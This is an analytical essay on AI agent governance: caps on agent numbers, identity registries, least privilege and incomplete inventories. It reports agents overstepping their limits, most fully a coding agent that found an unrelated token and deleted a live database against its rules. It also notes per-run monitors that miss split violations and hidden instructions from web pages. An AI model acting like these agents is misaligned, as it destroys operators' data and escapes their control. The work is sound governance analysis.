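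*AI Agent Governance*, a field guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports that some industry leaders expect millions or billions of agents soon. It calls society largely unprepared and says that only a few researchers are working on the problem. This is a reason to start early on any of these limits, but it doesn't favour one over another.

Reid, Tomašev, Hammond and their colleagues do not say how many agents would be too many, and it is hard to see how they could have chosen a number. They would have had to decide whether to count designs, deployments or instances, and then find a level at which the danger rises sharply. The harm and review formulas have no such level because both increase linearly.

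### One agent with administrator rights

The obvious objection to a cap is that the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. Replit's agent could do its damage because it had access to a live database. A thousand agents that could only read harmless data would have done none. In *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, Sharma (2026), a managing partner at the consultancy EY, similarly locates the main risk in what agents can access. He asks companies to give each agent a governed identity, enforce controls on its access and manage it from creation to retirement, but he doesn't ask them to run fewer agents.

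The objection is right about limits on the total number of agents. If Tarn had to halve its 2,000 deployments, it would presumably drop the ones it valued least. Many of those would be minor assistants with little access, so the risk of a disaster would barely change. But the argument from permissions, speed and number is only that more agents mean more risk when their permissions and speed stay the same. A second agent with administrator rights over the customer database adds roughly as much danger as the first.

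A better cap would count agents by what they can do. Tarn might allow any number of agents to read the calendar, twenty to send mail outside the company, and two to delete customer records. Sharma opens by complaining that most companies can say how many people have access to their financial systems, but few can say how many agents do. Counting by permission limits both number and access, and it would have drawn attention to an agent like Replit's before the accident. Its weakness is that permissions can be dangerous in combination, as with Tarn's agent that can both read contracts and send mail, so a company would also have to count combinations.

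A cap on the total makes more sense where every agent draws on the same limited resource, such as a shared allowance or the reviewers' time. Even there, a company could ration the resource directly, for example by giving each department a fixed number of review hours and letting it decide whether to use them on ten very active agents or a thousand that do little.

A cap on the total could also make individual agents more dangerous. A company allowed only 1,000 agents would have good reason to merge them, giving one agent the tools and permissions it had previously divided among five. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single very capable one, because overseers can watch and restrict what passes between the agents, while the reasoning inside one system is hidden. That advantage lasts only while people can read the messages, and Reid and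 colleagues warn that agents that work together for a long time may drift towards compressed communication that no person can follow.

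## The case for identifying every agent

Supporters of identification want people to be able to find out which agent caused harm and which person or company is responsible for it. Without that, even one agent could do damage for which nobody answers. A cap on the number of agents needs a figure that nobody has yet justified, but identification does not. Police can find a hit-and-run driver without knowing how many cars are on the road, because a registry links the licence plate to an owner. By the same reasoning, a million agents might be acceptable if each can be traced to the person or company responsible for it.

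### Tracing instead of counting

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and other researchers developed this argument in three papers. The first, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), proposes identifiers that show whether an agent is taking part in an interaction and which one, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Watermarks can already mark text and images as AI-generated. Identifiers can also accompany actions that leave nothing to watermark, such as transferring money or deleting a file.

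*IDs for AI Systems* compares such an identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which is unique to one aircraft and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. An agent's ID would likewise consist of a unique string and attached information, such as who runs the agent, what incidents it has caused and which other agent started it.

The third paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), proposes "identity binding", which means checking who a person or company is and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. This connects the agent to someone with legal standing. The agent itself isn't a legal entity, so a court can't hold it to a contract or make it pay damages. The link gives an investigator a place to start, but the person or company it identifies isn't necessarily to blame for everything the agent does. If an employee's agent causes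 harm, the employee, the manager who reviews the agent's work and the employer may all bear some responsibility.

Linking each agent's ID to its principal also helps against Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities to look like a crowd. Chan and colleagues cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. With linked IDs, a service can count principals instead of agents. The 1.5 million agents on the social network Moltbook would then have shown up as about 17,000 people. IDs without that link wouldn't prevent such fraud, since each fake listener could have its own.

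Hadfield and colleagues think the need to identify agents is becoming urgent. They point to the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Investigators eventually traced the agents responsible to OpenAI. In a future case, the attacker may cover their tracks, or an agent acting for no human may run on poorly monitored computers. The victims would then have nobody to pursue.

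### One claim, from registration to trace

Participants in the workshop that led to Hadfield and colleagues' article designed a system for tracing agents without revealing their owners in every transaction. Suppose a customer of Tarn, the invented insurer, has a personal agent that handles her insurance. The keys and signatures in this example follow a design from *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

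1. **Registration.** The customer proves who she is to an independent registry, which gives her agent a pseudonymous identifier. Like a licence plate, it means little by itself. The registry can also store a profile of the agent, with the model it uses, its supplier, what it may do and who authorised that.
2. **Credential.** The agent has two cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages, and anyone can check those signatures with the public key. An issuer signs a statement about the agent, which becomes its credential.
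3. **Presentation.** The agent sends Tarn a claim for a stolen bicycle. Tarn's system replies with a fresh random number, and the agent signs this number together with its credential. A thief who recorded an earlier exchange can't reuse the old reply, because the number has changed.
4. **Logging.** Tarn stores the claim, the time, the identifier and the signature. Reid and colleagues want logs to include messages between agents and intermediate results as well, so that an investigator can reconstruct the steps that led to a failure.
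5. **Tracing.** A month later, Tarn discovers that the bicycle never existed. It takes the identifier and the log to the registry, which discloses the customer's name if the law requires it.

Tarn doesn't have to run every check each time. It could ignore identity when an agent asks about opening hours, confirm that the identifier exists when an agent files a claim, and look up the agent's authorisation before paying money into a new bank account. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. They believe companies could begin with existing standards, without a new law or government body.

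The trace in step 5 depends on two separate links, as He, Shan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The signed log connects the action to the agent, and the registry connects the agent to the principal. If the agent caused the harm without signing anything, Tarn would need ordinary evidence to connect the agent to the harm.

Even a complete trace doesn't show where the imaginary bicycle came from. The customer may have asked for a false claim, the agent may have misread an old email, or a malicious web page may have given it hidden instructions. But Tarn would know whom to ask, which is the main benefit of identification.

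### Why the identity has to reach each copy

Issuing one ID for each agent design would be much easier than identifying every instance. But copies of a design can behave differently because users give them different instructions, an attacker hijacks one, or one malfunctions. Tarn has 40 designs and starts 15,000 instances a day. An investigator who knew only the design would have to examine an average of 375 instances for each day in question. Knowing the deployment would reduce that to seven or eight, and only an instance ID would reduce it to one. Reid and colleagues therefore want identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents, including sub-agents, and they count this among their foundational controls.

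Instance IDs need rules for copying. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests several for the companies that run AI systems:

- A session that a user saves and later reopens keeps its ID, because its history still affects how it behaves.
- If a user regenerates an answer and carries on from both versions, each branch gets its own ID, with a link to their common ancestor.
- When software combines several instances into a larger system, the combination gets a new ID that links to those of its parts.
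- A model that a customer has trained further gets a new system identifier, with a link to the original.

These links form a family tree. The paper gives the example of an agent that starts sub-agents at several AI companies and directs each to make scam calls. The telephone company requires an ID before connecting each call and stores it in the call record. After victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and then to its user. The paper acknowledges that the police could probably have found the same person through internet addresses. If so, IDs would save time in an investigation that was already possible. This benefit is fairly modest, though it grows if one person can start thousands of callers.

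The family tree can also have gaps. A user who copies the text of one session into a new one creates a descendant with no link to its ancestor. The company could look for such copies by comparing what its users type, but that would intrude on everyone's conversations. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests considering it only where the stakes are high.

Permissions have to pass down the tree as well. Otsuka and colleagues argue that each agent should pass on no more authority than it received, so that a chain of sub-agents can't accumulate powers that the principal never granted. OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to an account, handles one handover, but no standard in use can verify a long chain of them.

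Identification is also difficult when agents exist very briefly, such as for the 20 milliseconds that Hadfield and colleagues have in mind. When Xu and colleagues tested AgentDID on a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain, the delays were in the range of seconds. A two-second procedure would take 100 times as long as such an agent exists. The blockchain fees stayed below a dollar, but even ten cents per instance would cost Tarn $1,500 a day. An ordinary database would presumably be faster and cheaper, but registering each of these copies separately would still make little sense.

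A sub-agent can instead inherit its parent's identity. In a national system in China described by He and colleagues, sub-agents that connect through the same software as their parent also use the parent's key. They don't need their own registration, so it doesn't matter how briefly they exist. The disadvantage is that a signature can be traced to the right person but doesn't show whether the parent or one of its sub-agents acted.

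A company could probably combine the two approaches. The long-lived parent would go through the full identity check, and the company's system would automatically issue each sub-agent a short-lived certificate of the kind Otsuka and colleagues describe. Outsiders could then trace the principal, and the company could find the individual sub-agent if it kept records of which certificate went to which sub-agent.

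### Five registries and what each could count

A registry with an entry for every agent might provide a total, but a registry can serve its intended purpose well and still be of little use for counting agents. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs on their security, authentication, scalability and ease of maintenance. Most of these designs are meant to help agents and their developers find services and check what they can do.

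| Registry | Who keeps the entries | What an entry describes | What a count of entries would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | One central service, to which publishers submit entries | A server that offers tools to agents | Published tool servers |
| A2A Agent Cards | Each operator, usually on its own website | An agent's skills, address and login requirements | Public cards that a search could find |
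| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | A network of directory nodes | An agent's skills, needs and costs | Distinct descriptions of agents |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Microsoft's directory service for organisations | An agent's account and the policies that govern it | Agent accounts in one organisation |
| NANDA Index | A decentralised index | Signed claims about an agent's abilities | Agents that someone has indexed |

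The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way of connecting agents to tools. The MCP Registry lists the servers that provide those tools, not the agents that use them, so a thousand agents could use the same server without adding an entry.

A2A, or Agent2Agent, is Google's protocol for communication between agents. An operator describes its agent in a small file, called a card, at a standard web address. Someone could search the web for these cards, but one card might represent a single running instance or ten thousand. Agents that work only inside a company may have no public card.

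AGNTCY identifies each record by a digest, a kind of fingerprint that software calculates from the record's contents. This lets anyone check that nobody has altered the record, and lets different nodes recognise the same record. The digest is less helpful for counting agents, because ten thousand agents with identical descriptions would share one digest, and correcting a spelling mistake in one description would create a second.

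Entra comes closest to a useful count, because a company can give each deployment its own account there. But it wouldn't count the instances, and like any company inventory, it would miss agents that employees set up outside it.

A registry can count too many agents as well as too few. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) warns that entries may remain after people stop maintaining an agent or the agent stops sending updates. Its prototype registry keeps a permanent log of whether each agent is active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and takes that status into account in searches. But someone still has to notice that an agent has gone out of use. If everybody registered their agents and nobody removed them, the total would include every agent that had ever existed.

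An incomplete registry can still be good enough for tracing, which requires an entry only for the agent under investigation. But that entry must lead to a legal person, and it may not. The MCP Registry, for example, verifies a publisher's account on the code-sharing site GitHub and sometimes its control of a web domain, but either may lead an investigator only to a pseudonym.

### Official guidance

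Governments have mostly described the problem of agent identity without settling on a system. In an April 2026 survey, Otsuka and colleagues list two documents from Singapore. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) covers four dimensions of governance. The Cyber Security Agency's addendum on securing agents (October 2025) covers authentication and lists identity spoofing, in which an attacker poses as someone else's agent, as a threat.

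In the United States, NIST's concept paper on agent identity sets out five areas of work but does not explain how to implement them. A separate AI Agent Standards Initiative began in February 2026. Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but *IDs for AI Systems* points out that people may still not know which system it is.

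Technical standards are also incomplete. Otsuka and colleagues examined ten protocols, specifications and guidance documents and found that none covered the whole life of an agent's identity. The most mature standards deal with authentication, or checking who is making a request. Organisations that want to identify their agents have to combine several standards and fill the gaps themselves.

### Privacy

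Identifiers make harmless agents traceable to their owners, as well as harmful ones. A personal agent might book medical appointments, buy groceries and look for a new job, leaving its identifier at every service it uses. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that companies could follow these identifiers much as they use cookies to follow people across websites. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence the agent, and through it the user. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use leaked records to pick out valuable targets.

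Pseudonymous identifiers help protect privacy, because a shop can deal with an agent without learning whose it is. But if a single registry records which agent belongs to which person, one data breach or dishonest employee could expose everyone in it.

The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe divides this knowledge between two government agencies. A person first proves their identity, partly through a facial check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then sends a reference number, without the person's name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, which links the number to the person's agents. Shops, banks and online platforms receive only proof that a verified person stands behind the agent. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to get the number from the center and then the name from the ministry.

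He and colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding". It answers much of the objection about companies, since they can't leak or sell names they never had, even if they pool their records. A thief who stole one agency's database would get either names or agents, but not the links between them. Companies could still do some tracking, because an agent's public address is the same everywhere. Services that compared their records could build up a history of the agent, and if it books appointments for one household, that history may soon reveal which household it is.

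The system protects people much less from the state. Both agencies belong to the same government, which can compel them to cooperate, and no technical barrier stops an improper request that has the right paperwork. Neither agency notifies the person being traced. The center can see which agents belong to the same unnamed person, and can cut them all off if authorised government agencies request it. Dividing the records also makes abuse harder to detect, because no oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check a complete trace. He and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses, and concede that a system that required several parties to combine cryptographic keys would resist abuse better but be harder to run.

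They conclude that their design is defensible only where the courts effectively restrain the authorities, and they decline to judge whether that is true of China. Their institutions operate the system, and the lead author heads a company that helped develop it and owns part of the joint venture that runs it. They list the system's faults, which makes their description more credible, but they wrote before the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, and had no results from actual use. Their reply could reasonably persuade someone mainly worried about surveillance by companies, but not someone mainly worried about the government.

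Privacy also has a drawback for victims. If an anonymous agent cheats a trader, the trader can't look up the agent's owner and has to persuade the authorities to begin a trace.

### Agents that never register

A registry lists only the agents that people register, and people who intend to cause harm have the least reason to do so. The usual reply is that services can make registration worthwhile. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that banks could ask for an ID when an agent makes a large payment, and telephone and messaging companies could ask for one when an agent contacts people. Services could also admit unidentified agents but limit their speed. Secure web connections spread in a similar way. No central authority enforced them, but browsers warned people about sites that lacked them. Registration in China is voluntary, according to He and colleagues, who expect the pressure to register to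 grow as more services require it.

This reply is strongest for banks, which already check their customers' identities. An ordinary website would first have to recognise that a visitor was an agent. Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the tests for telling people from machines, tend to be unreliable. Agents can also write conventional programs that visit the site for them. A website that slowed down every visitor without an ID would also inconvenience people and ordinary software.

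Registered agents can be dangerous too. A criminal might pay someone to pass China's identity check once and then link any number of agents to that person at little extra cost. Even a successful trace would then lead to that person instead of the criminal. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, because other systems that require real names have produced one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes that attackers can register valid identities and copy models for almost nothing, which would allow one person to run a swarm of properly registered agents.

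An owner could also replace a registered agent's model with a malicious one. Ramil and colleagues propose to detect this by recording a fingerprint of the model and of the agent's usual behaviour. Fingerprinting behaviour may be difficult. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model can respond differently to the same input, which leaves no stable pattern to compare.

Certificates can also mislead people. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

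Identification also depends on wide adoption, because an ID is useful only if others recognise it. The first company to give its agents IDs may gain little until its customers and suppliers ask for them. Chan and colleagues contrast this with tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions, which help a company even if nobody else uses them. They suggest that organisations with very limited resources might concentrate on those tools.

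## The case for controlling actions and letting numbers grow

The third proposal is that an organisation should control what each agent may do and let the number it runs grow with demand. Its supporters argue that harm comes from actions, that a cap would reduce the value agents bring, and that bans lead employees to use agents without approval. A cap would not have stopped Replit's coding agent from deleting a database, because a single agent did the damage. An identifier would have shown whose agent it was, but only after the records were gone.

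### Gartner's six steps

Gartner makes the argument about bans directly. Gartner says that blocking or restricting agents is no long-term solution, because employees who can't work with approved tools will probably turn to unapproved ones, which are riskier. Alongside its forecast, it recommended six steps in April 2026:

1. Set rules for who may build and share agents, and which systems they may connect to.
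2. Build a central inventory that includes unsanctioned agents.
3. Give each agent an identity and permissions, review them, and retire agents that nobody needs.
4. Control what information agents can reach, and keep it up to date.
5. Monitor what agents do, and correct those that exceed their scope.
6. Train employees to use agents responsibly.

This policy still limits growth somewhat, since restricting who may build agents and retiring unneeded ones both hold the number down. The second step also requires some counting. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* argues that a company doesn't have control if it can't say how many agents it has, who created them and what they can reach. But the inventory exists so that the company can attach rules to each agent, and a list of deployments is enough for that. Tarn, the invented insurer, would need a list of 2,000 entries, but wouldn't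 need to know how many instances were running at noon.

Gartner's announcement gives no evidence for its claim about bans. Communicate Online's *Firms lacking AI people strategies risk talent losses by 2027* cites another Gartner figure, that 88% of workers with access to their company's AI tools also use personal ones. This complicates the claim, because it shows that providing approved tools doesn't stop workers from using others. A ban may still make matters worse, but showing that would require comparing companies that have a ban with companies that don't.

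### Least privilege for an agent

The main method of controlling actions is least privilege, the principle that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Security engineers have used it since the 1970s. In July 2026, Microsoft published guidance on how to apply it to agents.

The company first gives the agent its own account, with a named owner and a written purpose. On Microsoft's cloud, the account can be a managed identity. The agent's software then gets its access tokens from the platform, so developers don't need to put a key in a settings file.

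Microsoft recommends building each role, or bundle of permissions, around a small task, such as creating a draft support ticket, rather than around a department. Reading and writing get separate roles, and each role covers only certain data. If a job needs extra permissions, the agent receives them and loses them when the job ends.

The agent also gets only the tools its task needs. In Microsoft's examples, a tool for drafting email can't send anything until the user approves, and a tool for updating customer records can change only certain fields for certain customers.

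Finally, software checks each request just before the tool runs. This check must run outside the model, because a model may misread its instructions or follow ones an attacker planted. Microsoft also wants the receiving system to check the request again, in case an earlier check failed.

In *Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a post on Microsoft's security community blog, ashwinijwaghmare7 describes a design in which the software making this check can allow an action, deny it, require approval, or allow it with sensitive data masked. Suppose a finance analyst may create purchase orders of up to 50,000, and the analyst's agent tries to create one for 70,000. The agent has access to the purchasing system, but the order waits until someone with more authority approves it. The software applies rules about where data may go before it considers approval, so a manager can't approve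 an action that breaks those rules.

### One deleted database

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent was working in a test copy of the company's system when a credential failed. It searched for another, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent apparently assumed that this would affect only the test copy. The deletion took nine seconds and violated the written rules the agent had been given against destructive actions.

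With least privilege, the same agent could have made the same mistake and done much less damage:

| Measure | What happened | What least privilege would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Own identity | The agent used a token that Crane had created for managing web domains | With no long-lived token on the disk, the agent would have had nothing to find |
| Narrow role | The token could delete live data | A token for the test copy could at worst have destroyed the test copy |
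| Few tools | The agent could send any command to Railway | Without a general command line, it would have had no way to send the deletion |
| Check before the action | Railway verified the token and deleted the volume at once | Railway would have held the deletion until a person approved it |

Any one of these measures might have been enough. The list of approved tools is the easiest to get wrong, because even a short list offers little protection if one tool on it can run any command.

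Railway and Crane disagree about whether a safer token was available. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, though he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane says every token gave full control. They may be talking about different limits. Abdelwahab's project tokens are limited in where they work, while Crane wanted a token that could only change domains. A token restricted to the test environment should still have protected the live database.

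Railway later recovered the data. It now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion, which helps even when the permissions are wrong.

Amazon also blamed permissions for an interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, which the *Financial Times* had attributed to AI. Amazon told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". It sells Kiro, the coding agent in question, so it has an interest in blaming permissions. But its remedy fits that explanation, since it now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

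### Do wider rollouts bring more value?

Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people in May and June 2025 and found that organisations able to extend generative AI beyond "low-risk and trusted users" were 3.3 times more likely to report higher value from it. The respondents worked in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, at organisations with at least 250 employees, in any industry except IT software. IDM's *Governance Gaps Stall AI Agent Adoption* appears to cover the same sample and describes the respondents as managers of IT applications. Gartner's announcement doesn't give the wording of the question or the two percentages behind the ratio, which could be 90% against 27% or 10% against 3%.

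The finding is about who may use generative AI, not how many agents run. Generative AI also includes chatbots that take no actions.

Even for generative AI, the correlation doesn't show that restriction lowers value. Companies may expand a tool because it has already proved valuable, or because their work suits it. Suppose 100 companies have suitable work and 100 don't. Half of the first group and a tenth of the second get high value, however widely they roll out the tool. If 90 of the suited companies expand it and only 10 of the others do, 46 of the 100 that expanded will report high value (45 + 1), against 14 of the 100 that didn't (5 + 9). The companies that expanded are 3.3 times as likely to report high value, even though restriction doesn't lower any company's chance of high value in this example.

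Gartner itself calls limiting generative AI to low-risk and trusted users "a common, necessary practice". The same survey found that organisations that regularly assess their AI systems were over three times more likely to report high value. Supporters of tighter control could therefore cite the survey too, but their argument would have the same weakness.

Gartner has been more cautious about agents. In June 2025, it predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, and advised them to use agents only where the value was clear (Gartner, 2025). In a survey it published that September, 26% of respondents expected agents to transform productivity, 53% expected a significant but perhaps not transformative effect, and 20% expected marginal gains (Gartner, 2025). This evidence is a decent argument against a cap that would block useful agents, but a weaker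 one for leaving the number entirely to demand, since employees can also want agents that aren't worth running.

### Agents that exceed their permissions

Least privilege only works if companies apply it, and many seem not to. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, and 53% said their agents exceed them occasionally or sometimes. The Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals online in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

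Zenity's chief executive said that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", but that figure counts everyone who didn't answer "never", including those who answered "occasionally". Some of the 8% who did answer "never" may have violations they haven't noticed, since only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. The survey is good evidence that violations are common, but poor evidence of how often a typical agent causes them.

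Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that is supposed to suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote. The agent can do this only because it has access to the mail system, so it has exceeded what its owner intended but not what the software allowed. The Alliance therefore recommends that companies check agents' actions as they happen rather than slow their adoption of agents. Zenity sells such checks, but the recommendation is sound for a case like this one. If the agent shouldn't send mail, the company can remove its permission to do so.

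Other intentions are harder to turn into permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent can perform almost any kind of task, so nobody can write one fixed policy for it as a developer might for an ordinary program. The person who gives the agent its task may know nothing about security. An overly strict policy also causes trouble. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these controls by how many attacks they prevent, how many legitimate actions they block and how much they burden users. An employee whose agent is repeatedly blocked has the same reason to look for an unsanctioned one as an employee whose company bans agents.

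Training can make agents more restrained. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to avoid using authority that a task didn't need. On 500 new tasks, its rate of such errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. If that is a share of runs, Tarn's 15,000 daily instances would still produce about 120 errors a day. The paper concludes that training doesn't replace permission checks.

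Some companies already have people review only the riskier actions. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, reported by TechIntelPro, 53% of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review the rest. These companies still can't let demand alone determine how many agents they run, because they have a limited number of reviewers.

### Harmless actions that add up

Checking every action still misses harm that no single action causes. Suppose one agent at Tarn is allowed to read contracts and save summaries to a shared drive, and a second is allowed to read the drive and email customers. Each agent has a narrow role that fits its job. Together they can send one customer's contract terms to a different customer, even though every action passes its check.

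*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows in a formal model that each agent can satisfy a safety condition while the system they form violates it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) covers cases in which two separate runs each obey the rules but together break a policy. It proves that a monitor that examines one run at a time can't detect these violations without also flagging runs that obey the rules. Nine language models approved almost every action when they saw the actions one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs.

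The number of agents matters much more if they can combine in this way. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) studies skills, which are add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, and observes that the number of possible chains grows far faster than the number of skills. The same is true of agents. If any three agents can form a chain, and the order matters, ten agents can form 720 chains and forty can form 59,280. If each chain independently has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 0.7% with ten agents and 45% with forty. These figures overstate the danger at a typical company, where chains share causes and most agents can't reach one another. But they show why a rule that is safe enough for each agent may not stay safe as the number of connected agents grows.

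A company can respond by checking the combined result. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reviews what several agents have jointly produced before anyone can use it. In controlled experiments, the rate at which prohibited results got through fell from 86% to zero. The system also still delivered the results that the rules allowed, which matters because blocking everything would also have reached zero. A real company would have to define its prohibited combinations in advance, which is harder than in an experiment.

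It could also look for dangerous connections before the agents run. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a map with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first could influence the second. The two must be able to exchange messages, or the first must be able to write to something the second reads. The resources they can reach must also be far enough apart in the company's structure. The paper's formula puts two resources 1/2 apart if they belong to different departments and 1/8 apart if they belong to different parts of the same department. Sensitive data can up to double either distance. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore pick out connections between departments and ignore those within one.

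At Tarn, the map would have an arrow from the contract agent to the mail agent if their resources belonged to different departments. An arrow means only that influence is possible, so security staff would still need to decide which connections need a check or narrower permissions. Parisel presents the map as an addition to least privilege and demonstrates it on a hypothetical company. To draw it, a company needs a list of its agents and everything each of them can read, write or approve. If the list omits an agent, the map would also omit every chain that runs through that agent.

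## Why organisations cannot count their agents

An inventory is an organisation's list of its agents, with their owners and permissions, and most inventories seem to be incomplete. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals, and 82% said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Half of those had done so more than once. Some agents are never listed and others share an entry, so an inventory can leave out hundreds of agents. The same inventory can also be too long because some agents stay on it long after people stop using them.

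### Agents that nobody had to buy

Business software used to leave records because somebody signed a contract, the finance department paid an invoice, and IT installed the program. People can now set up an agent without any of these steps. Tools such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce let them build agents with little or no programming, and IBM notes that such tools encourage departments to deploy agents quickly. An employee at Tarn, the invented insurer, could write a paragraph of instructions in a tool the company already pays for, connect it to the claims mailbox, and have an agent running within a morning. IT would not know about the agent unless the tool reported it.

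Respondents to the Alliance's survey most often found unknown agents in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plug-ins (47%). Forty per cent named workflows that developers had created for themselves. Business units also bypass IT to adopt AI, according to more than two-thirds of the senior technology executives surveyed for the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026).

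Organisations often have no rules for employees to follow when they start an agent. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Oasis Security, which sells identity software, 78% of organisations had no policy for creating identities for AI systems. Many employees are also in a position to start an agent. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43% of organisations said that more than half of their employees use agents regularly.

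Employees can also work entirely outside the company's systems. Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed* (2026) describes a survey by Veeam, a data-management company, in which only a quarter of organisations gave all their employees approved AI tools. Companies commonly respond to unapproved tools with training, access controls and network monitoring, but an employee can avoid the monitoring by switching to a personal device. Dataconomy cites the security company Netskope's finding that 47% of generative AI users work through personal accounts. Many of them probably only chat, but when an employee starts an agent this way, the employer has no account or invoice that would reveal it.

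Suppliers also add agents to software that a company has used for years. In the Alliance's survey of 418 people, run for Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, 40% of respondents had found unknown agents in subscription software with built-in automation. Suppose Tarn's customer-service system receives an overnight update, after which an agent reads complaints and answers the simple ones. The system already had permission to read complaints and send mail, so the update needs no new permission from Tarn. The agent runs on the supplier's computers, and Tarn pays for it as part of the subscription. Staff may find out about the agent only when a customer quotes one of its replies.

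### One login, many agents

A company without a list of agents can still list the accounts in its systems, which works as long as each agent has its own. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports on a different Cloud Security Alliance survey, also from January 2026, of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access control for agents and other software, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. One question was how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action:

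- 52% said an application or workload identity, meaning an account for a piece of software
- 43% said a shared or generic service account
- 36% said a dedicated identity for the agent
- 31% said the identity of a human user
- 12% were unsure

The answers add up to 174%, so many organisations must use more than one of these arrangements. That makes a count of accounts hard to correct. A shared account makes many agents look like one, as at Tarn, where 2,000 deployments use 25 credentials. An agent that works under an employee's login adds nothing to the count, because the employee's account is already counted. An application account could represent one agent or fifty. A company that used only one arrangement could at least work out whether its total was too high or too low.

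Staff might try to identify agents by behaviour that is rare in people, such as updating a customer record every five seconds. But only 32% of the respondents said they could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. Baron's summary describes the other 68% as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" them. This overstates the result, because some of the 68% may be able to tell them apart fairly well.

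### Agents that vanish and agents that linger

A company can scan its systems for running agents, but a scan records only what is running at that moment. Tarn's instances last about six minutes each, so hourly scans over its ten-hour day would find only about 1,500 of the 15,000. An hourly scan has a one in 1,800 chance of catching a sub-agent that lasts two seconds. Scanning every minute would catch nearly all the six-minute instances but still only one in thirty of the two-second sub-agents. A scan run at midnight to avoid disrupting work might find no agents.

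Agents can start more agents, as Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) points out, so even the person who started the work may not know how many agents it used. A company could record them all, however briefly they ran, by logging every start, but only on platforms that let it turn on such a log.

Short-lived instances are less of a problem for an inventory of deployments, because the deployment remains after its instances finish. The harder case is an agent that writes instructions for a new kind of helper, uses it for one job and discards it, because neither the helper nor its instructions exist by the next scan.

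Other agents remain on record for too long. When an employee leaves, the organisation stops their salary and collects their laptop, but nothing comparable happens to a project's agents when the project ends. Idle agents are easy to overlook because they cost little and make no mistakes. In the Token Security survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports a survey in which companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. Many of these pilots had access to real systems through credentials that nobody removed. Cequence benefits from this finding because it sells software that monitors agents and checks their authority, but the finding is consistent with the low share of organisations that have a retirement process.

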